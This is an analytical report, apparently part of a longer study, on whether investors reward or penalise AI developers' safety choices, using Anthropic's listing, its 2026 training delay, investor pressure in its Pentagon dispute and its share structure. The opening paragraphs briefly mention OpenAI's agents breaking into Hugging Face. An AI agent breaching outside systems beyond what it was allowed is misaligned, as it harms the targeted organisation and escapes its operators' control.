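Microsoft's shares are even less useful for judging how investors responded when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Microsoft is worth $3 trillion, owns a quarter of OpenAI, and has abnormal returns with a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, OpenAI would have to lose about 41% of its $852 billion valuation before the effect on Microsoft's shares stood out. The figure would be about 14% for a company closer to SoftBank's position, worth $200 billion, with a tenth of OpenAI and shares twice as volatile as Microsoft's.

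The choice of date is also a problem. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. Shareholders in Microsoft and SoftBank had little reason to react to the first announcement, so a study that used 16 July would probably find no reaction, whatever they later thought of OpenAI.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic set its offer price at $83 on 18 November, above its range of $70 to $78. Prices in the grey market, where traders bet on a share before it lists, had implied a 27% gain. The shares opened 34% above the offer price the next day (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By the close, the gain had halved to 17% (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*).

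| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 25 November, lowest | $73.85 | −11% |
| 25 November, close | $82.79 | −0.3% |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | +11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |

On 18 November, just before Anthropic listed, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Nolan reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the coalition behind the statement. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke at the protest.

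Anthropic sold its shares above the planned range despite the criticism. But the scientists signed their statement on the day the company set its price, so buyers had little time to reconsider. Anthropic had also warned about the dangers of advanced AI in its prospectus, and several safety researchers had already broken with the company, so many buyers would have allowed for such criticism in their offers.

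The first-day gain doesn't measure approval either, because it depends on the offer price the company sets. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares. If it had charged $97.17 a share, it would have raised almost $14 billion more and the first-day gain would have been zero, even though investors valued the company the same. SpaceX, which owns a developer with a much worse public record on safety, gained 19% on its first day in June.

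Investors also disagree so much about Anthropic's value that any adjustment for safety would be hard to see. Constantin reports that in October the research firm New Constructs thought the company might be worth as little as $144 billion. The highest analyst price target in late November was $300 a share, which implies a value of about $4 trillion, or 28 times as much.

Anthropic's shares first closed below $83 on 24 November and hit their low the next day, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). Zoller (2026), in *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus*, links the fall to a broad sell-off in technology shares. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, also blames a scandal surrounding Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Neither article mentions Anthropic's safety record as a cause.

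The shares then rose for six sessions in a row, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The rise ended after a report that OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was nearly 20% below its target. Anthropic's shares fell about 3% in overnight trading and Nvidia's fell nearly 5%, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Other AI companies' shares had also fallen in October after news of weak revenue at OpenAI.

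### The delay of 30 November 2026

On the morning of 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Nolan adds that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved.

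Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9%, adding about $190 billion to the company's value. The market also rose, so the table shows how much of Anthropic's rise remains after subtracting different benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's rise | Anthropic's extra rise | Value of the extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.65% | 15.2% | $186 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.45% | 14.4% | $177 billion |
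| Nasdaq, if Anthropic moves twice as much | 2.9% | 13.0% | $159 billion |
| Philadelphia chip index | 2.7% | 13.2% | $161 billion |
| CoreWeave, an AI cloud company | About 9% | About 7% | $84 billion |

The figures for the chip index and CoreWeave come from newsit.gr's *Wall Street* (2026). CoreWeave is the strictest benchmark, but its share price may also reflect news about the company itself. Alphabet, which rose by 7.35%, would be a poor benchmark because it owns Anthropic shares and had good news about Gemini.

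Anthropic had only five daily returns before 30 November, far too few to estimate how its shares normally move with the market, though its later prices help a little. The table shows its price changes before and after the announcement, excluding 30 November.

| Closing prices | Trading days | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 25 November | 4 | −14.8% |
| 25 to 27 November | 1 | +11.0% |
| 30 November to 2 December | 2 | +5.0% |
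| 2 to 3 December | 1 | +8.3% |

The daily standard deviation is about 8%, calculated by squaring each change, dividing it by the number of days, averaging the results and taking the square root. Anthropic's extra rise of 14.4% against the Nasdaq therefore has a t-statistic of 1.8. With so few observations, the threshold for statistical significance is a t-statistic of about 2.8 instead of the usual 2, so only an extra rise of more than 22% would be significant. The data are consistent with any effect from a fall of 8% to a rise of 36%.

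The 8% estimate is probably somewhat too high because it includes market-wide movements. If Anthropic's shares normally moved 4% a day, the t-statistic would be 3.6 and the rise would be very unlikely to be chance. But something other than the delay could still have caused it.

### Other reasons for the rise

MSCI added Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares it contains, and most do so near the close on the day of the change. About 376 million Anthropic shares traded that day, 27% more than usual, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. That equals 38% of the shares sold in the listing.

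The timing of the trades fits this explanation for part of the rise. At about 1.30 p.m. in New York the shares stood at $102.32, up 11.4%, and roughly 145 million had traded, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). More than 60% of the day's trading therefore happened in the last two and a half hours, along with about 4.5 percentage points of the rise. Index funds can't easily explain the other 11 points, since MSCI had announced the change ten days earlier and other investors could have bought in advance. If the funds' forced buying had caused the whole rise, it should also have faded once they finished, but the shares were higher two days later. But more index funds were due to buy in December, which may have supported the price.

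The weekend's rumours about RSA-2048, an encryption method that banks use widely, are another possible cause. Tangermann thought they were the main reason for the rise. On Monday *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026) reported that an announcement was coming, but about newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

Anthropic published its results that evening, and they posed no immediate threat to the internet. If investors had bought the shares expecting something much bigger, the price should have dropped on Tuesday. It dipped by 2.6% before trading opened, but Tangermann reports that the shares were holding up that morning. This is evidence that the rumours were not the main cause, unless investors were still impressed by what Anthropic's models had found.

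Investors also had good news about revenue. MarketBeat cites an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's revenue run rate could reach about $89 billion in December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. If investors valued the company in proportion to its run rate and had expected no growth, this increase alone would justify a 10% rise in its valuation. They surely expected some growth, so the real effect would have been smaller.

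AI shares had begun to recover before Amodei's announcement. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) describes investors buying back into AI companies after severe falls earlier in the month. Anthropic's shares had gained 11% on the previous trading day, so a second large rise may have been part of the same recovery.

Some of the news about the delay may also have been old. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed that the company put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model from theft. If this was the same delay, investors already knew much of this when they bought shares in the listing.

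### Did investors welcome the delay?

Delaying all of a company's future profits by six weeks would lower its value by about 1.6% at a discount rate of 15%, or $20 billion for Anthropic. The delay could explain all of the extra rise against the Nasdaq only if investors thought it brought benefits worth almost $200 billion. If the only benefit was a lower chance of an accident that destroys the company, the delay would have to reduce that chance by about 16 percentage points. It is hard to believe investors thought six weeks of extra work would reduce the risk that much.

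Investors may have seen other benefits. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) mentions a view that putting safety ahead of speed will leave a company in a better position with regulators, but adds that outsiders can't tell which factor drove the price. The Democrats' victories in the midterm elections had made stricter rules more likely. Amodei also proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. If investors thought the announcement made such a law more likely, they could have expected rivals to slow down as well.

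It is also possible that investors disliked the delay. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models too, and that Amodei described the delays as costly. If the other news alone would have raised the price by 18%, the delay could have lowered it by 2% and the shares would still have closed up nearly 16%. MarketBeat's automated summary listed the delay as bad news for the shares.

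The delay tightened Anthropic's safety measures, so even a clearly positive reaction wouldn't prove that investors punish backsliding. The delay was partly meant to stop thieves from copying the new model, which would be a valuable asset for shareholders. An investor could welcome both that protection and the end of a promise that protects only outsiders, since both might raise profits.

A better test could come in January if Anthropic starts training before it has met the goals it set for the delay, because it would then be weakening a public promise while its shares are trading. By then researchers would have about 40 days of prices instead of five, though that is still too few for a standard event study.

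## What venture, strategic and sovereign investors say and demand

The rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November reflected the decisions of thousands of buyers, so it can't show what any one of them thinks about safety. Investors' statements, the conditions they attach to their investments and their behaviour in disputes are more direct evidence. Statements are the weakest evidence, because an investor can praise safety without giving anything up. Conditions are more informative, but developers and investors keep most of their contracts secret.

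### Venture funds

In November 2023 the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary commitments on responsible AI for startups and their investors. More than 35 venture firms signed up, including General Catalyst. The nonprofit asked companies to forecast risks, test their products and be open about how they work, but set no penalty for companies that ignored the commitments or for funds that invested in those companies.

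A signatory could therefore buy shares in a developer that had just weakened its safety promises and still keep its own pledge. General Catalyst has since invested in Anthropic, but the investment doesn't show whether the firm honoured the commitments. A refusal to invest or a safety clause in a contract would be better evidence, but funds rarely publish either. Many funds may also lack the expertise to act on their commitments, as the survey of venture-capital practitioners suggested.

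Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that owns part of OpenAI, has been more open about what it opposes. In a 2023 manifesto, its co-founder Marc Andreessen listed "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules, especially state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also funded it. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

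Political spending of this kind can make financial sense. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of shares in AI companies and expects strict rules to reduce their value by 5%, or $500 million. Spending $50 million would be worthwhile if it made those rules more than 10 percentage points less likely. But a fund that fights new laws won't necessarily pay more for a developer that weakens its own promises. Unlike a law, a voluntary promise restrains only the developer that made it, not the other AI companies in the fund's portfolio.

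It is hard to find public examples of a large venture fund refusing to invest in a leading developer, or selling its stake, because the developer weakened a safety commitment. Funds that decline rarely explain why in public, so the lack of examples is only modest evidence that none objected.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Cloud companies and chipmakers have the most to gain from a developer's growth. According to thezvi, Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on cloud computing with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the listing price.

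These sales could repay a supplier even if its shares in the developer never rose. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, a firm that trades private shares and has a stake in Anthropic, puts Amazon's total investment commitment at up to $33 billion. If Amazon kept 30% of the revenue from its $110 billion cloud contract as profit, it would earn back the full $33 billion.

A safety pause wouldn't reduce these payments, because Anthropic owes them regardless of use. The pause would affect Amazon mainly through later contracts and the value of its stake in Anthropic. If a six-week delay costs a developer 1.6% of its value, as estimated earlier, a $100 billion stake would lose $1.6 billion.

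The contracts put pressure on Anthropic even if no supplier asks it to hurry. About $69.8 billion of its purchases and leases fall due within 12 months, while revenue at the third-quarter pace would be about $68 billion a year. Anthropic has enough cash for a pause of a few weeks, but one of a year or more could leave it paying for unused computers while rivals took its customers.

Nvidia has less reason to care which developer wins, since it sells chips to all of them. If OpenAI delayed a model and customers moved to Anthropic, Nvidia could sell the chips to Anthropic instead. It would lose more from a rule that slowed every developer.

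Suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft also have reasons to want safe models, because they sell developers' models to their own cloud customers, who might blame them for an accident. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI contains one of the few published conditions about safety. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Those rights include models developed after artificial general intelligence, subject to appropriate safety guardrails. This condition limits what Microsoft can do with powerful models, but it doesn't reduce OpenAI's funding if OpenAI loosens its own safety policy.

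### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

In early 2026 some of Anthropic's investors had to decide how to respond when the company kept a promise that could lose it business. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using the model to power autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Defence officials said the bans were unnecessary because such uses were already illegal.

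Reuters' *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards* draws on accounts from seven people familiar with the matter. Amodei discussed the dispute with major investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq also contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. The investors told Anthropic that they still supported it but wanted a solution. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". Reuters did not report that any investor had threatened to withhold money or told Amodei to drop the bans.

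Investors were mainly afraid that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed that the label would force government contractors to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of their business, although Anthropic disputed his authority to require that. Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $15 billion a year at its run rate of $19 billion. Losing a tenth of that would have cost Anthropic $1.5 billion a year, far more than its entire $200 million Pentagon contract.

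Some investors also thought that if Amodei appeared to give in, he would alienate employees and the consumers who had chosen Claude because of his stance. Claude had just become the most-downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. These investors were treating the promise as a source of commercially valuable trust, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts, but the trust came more from staff and consumers than from the customer that wanted the promise broken.

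Few investors defended Anthropic in public. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's Jassy declined to take the company's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, so Amazon had a lot to lose if Anthropic suffered, but Amazon also had its own relationship with the government to protect. Some investors gave reasons other than disagreement for staying silent. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the dispute, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

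Some of them could object indirectly through an industry group. According to Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026), the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, sent a letter expressing concern about reports that the government might apply such a label over a procurement dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic.

The Pentagon applied the label anyway. A federal judge later found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The company still lost defence work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that, by September, the Pentagon's technology chief said 90% of its classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic.

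Anthropic's run rate nevertheless passed $47 billion by late May, so the investors who feared that the dispute would devastate its business were wrong, at least in the short term. They may still have been right about the danger if the court case prevented most of the damage. Their behaviour suggests that they cared about the promise mainly for its effect on sales and staff. They might therefore object to a developer weakening a promise only if they expected customers or employees to leave.

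### Gulf money

Gulf states have invested in all three leading private American developers, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has backed each one. Like other funds with stakes in rivals, MGX therefore has less to lose if customers leave one developer for another over a broken promise.

Anthropic was slower than its rivals to accept Gulf money. It had declined money from Saudi Arabia, according to The American Bazaar, which cites CNBC. But in July 2025 Amodei told staff in a leaked internal message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he acknowledged this would enrich dictators. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

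Amodei thought the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that staying at the frontier of AI would be substantially harder without it. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Accepting Gulf money shows how a developer can relax a principle to attract investors even if none of them has asked it to. It wasn't safety backsliding, though, because it didn't change how Anthropic tested or restricted its models.

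MGX took part in Anthropic's funding round seven months later. Anthropic may not have needed the money so urgently, since by the end of June 2026 it had used up less than $10 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. But Amodei couldn't have known in 2025 how quickly revenue would grow, and a large cash reserve makes suppliers more willing to sign long contracts.

The Emirati deal proposed for OpenAI's autumn 2026 round reportedly includes an option to lease computing capacity in the region, the clearest reported sign of what Gulf investors want. States that want data centres and access to AI may prefer a developer that expands quickly. They would also have reason to worry about safety if their governments came to depend on its models, but no reported term would reduce a Gulf fund's investment if OpenAI weakened its safety policy.

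### The conditions attached to the money

Several large investments in developers have come with conditions. The table shows the best-known ones.

| Investment | Condition | If the developer fails to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| $6.6 billion in OpenAI, October 2024 | Become a for-profit company within two years | Investors could ask for their money back |
| $40 billion for OpenAI, led by SoftBank, 2025 | Restructure by the end of 2025 | The round could shrink to $20 billion |
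| $35 billion for OpenAI from Amazon, 2026 | List on a stock exchange or reach artificial general intelligence | Amazon doesn't have to pay |
| Part of Amazon's commitment to Anthropic | Reach agreed milestones | Amazon can withhold those instalments |

The published conditions for investment in OpenAI involve a change of structure, a listing or a technical breakthrough, and none mentions keeping a safety commitment. Amazon's milestones for Anthropic could in principle include safety tests, but Amazon, as a supplier, would more likely tie them to sales or computing use. Contracts may also contain undisclosed safety conditions.

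Some of these terms can make caution more expensive. If OpenAI delayed its listing by six months to improve safety, it would wait six months longer for Amazon's $35 billion. At a discount rate of 15%, that delay would cost about $2.4 billion. Altman cited new safety requirements when he ruled out a listing in 2026, so OpenAI was willing to bear at least some cost of this kind.

OpenAI's investors had asked for the restructuring, and SoftBank's deadline for it may have helped safety by accident. OpenAI could have lost up to $20 billion if it didn't restructure in time, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block the change. This gave the attorneys general a strong bargaining position when they demanded the safety committee, the best-known safety condition in the restructuring.

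An investor who wanted to promote safety could withhold part of an instalment until an outside auditor confirmed that the developer had run the tests it promised. Withholding 5% of Amazon's $35 billion would hold back $1.75 billion. The parties would have to agree on the tests in advance, and the developer might turn to a less demanding investor instead. A developer is therefore most likely to accept such a clause when it has few other sources of money, which is also when delaying a release would hurt it most.

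Investors can already threaten to sue a developer that lies to them about its tests, as in the Zenefits case. They have no similar claim if it openly revises its safety policy, unless it promised them in a contract not to.

### Why Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote its founders

Shareholders who dislike a company's conduct can normally vote against its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure with five classes of share, in which ordinary shareholders can't win such a vote without the founders' support.

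| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Together, 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

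The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. Class A and Class F shareholders elect the other three. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so they can decide all three elections, and public investors can't elect a director on their own even if they all vote together. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, according to thezvi, so neither has a say in general votes despite owning more than $100 billion of Anthropic.

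Investors used to have a stronger check on the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" to protect their interests. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust after the listing. Outside investors can't do so without the founders, who hold more than half of the general votes.

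The law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter had praised the earlier check. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) summarises their argument that guardians of a company's mission can hurt investors and defeat their own purpose. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided, against Unilever's wishes, to end a licence to sell the ice cream in Israel.

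Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings. Unilever later gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel, the opposite of what the directors wanted. The six-month fall overstates the effect of the directors' decision, because investors also reacted badly to Unilever's attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business in January 2022. Still, the case gives investors a reason to fear directors who put a mission before profit and can't easily be removed.

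Anthropic's investors had similar worries after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, investors and clients contacted Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, that weekend to ask whether the same could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. They seem to have been asking for stability rather than for Anthropic to abandon caution.

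Founder control makes it easier for Anthropic to keep an expensive promise, because shareholders who wanted faster releases could not vote the founders out. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company told investors it had chosen not to develop image and video generation, partly to save computing power for research and safety. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

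The same votes would protect the founders from shareholders who objected to a weaker promise. The trust could respond by replacing its four directors, but its existence didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. Limiting investors' power therefore doesn't ensure that a developer keeps its safety commitments.

It also does not remove the founders' financial motives. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, for the seven founders. These were worth about $141 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80% to charity, which would leave them about $28 billion. A safety decision that lowered the share price by 1% would still cost them about $280 million in total, and their charities another $1.1 billion.

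Shareholders without enough votes can object by selling, but many of Anthropic's early investors can't sell yet. Agreements signed before the listing stop most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days, and the founders and holders of more than 0.5% for up to a year, with some earlier sales allowed. If Anthropic weakened a commitment in January 2027, those who had invested because of its earlier promises might still be unable to sell, so the first reaction in the share price would come mainly from people who bought shares in or after the listing.

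### What analysts watch and what investors say they want

Analysts have begun to treat safety and governance as business risks. Before the filing became public, PitchBook gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8 and expected it to end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once investors had seen the details, the widest range on its scorecard. Founder control was one of the unknowns. The final structure gave the founders a majority of general votes, yet Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range, so any discount for governance was too small to stop the offer from succeeding.

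Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI for investors who consider companies' social and environmental conduct. It uses two events, Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, to examine areas such as safety, transparency and accountability. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within days of its launch because of a US government directive. Sustainalytics treats the later swing in valuation as evidence of the risk of government intervention.

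Investors could reasonably value a developer lower if they thought a government might withdraw its main product overnight. But neither event was safety backsliding, and Anthropic's later prices showed no lasting discount. Sustainalytics also suggests watching whether businesses adopt a developer's models and keep using them, since problems with adoption or retention may appear before revenue falls. This advice assumes that investors will care about safety largely because customers do.

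Investors express more concern when pollsters ask them directly. In October 2025, JUST Capital (2025) published surveys of American investors and the public, conducted with the Harris Poll and the charity Robin Hood. Most people in both groups thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety. Both groups also worried more about accidents and misuse than about competition with other countries. But the investors wanted most of the profits from AI to go to shareholders.

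JUST Capital claims that 5% of companies' AI spending would amount to hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies would have to spend $4 trillion on AI for 5% to equal even $200 billion, so the claim is hard to reconcile with a single year's spending. The percentage also depends on what counts as AI spending. Anthropic reported using 6% of its research computing for safety, which would be 3% of its total computing if research took up half.

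Semafor's *Investors vs. the public* (2025) quotes JUST Capital's chief executive, Martin Whittaker, saying that investors are "giving business leaders permission to focus on safety and social stability". Investors lose nothing by giving permission until safety reduces their profits. A survey asking how much profit they would give up for safety would test their support better, and a contract requiring the spending would be stronger evidence still. Five per cent of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic must pay for purchases and leases over 12 months is about $3.5 billion. No published investment term requires Anthropic or OpenAI to spend that much, or any fixed amount, on safety.
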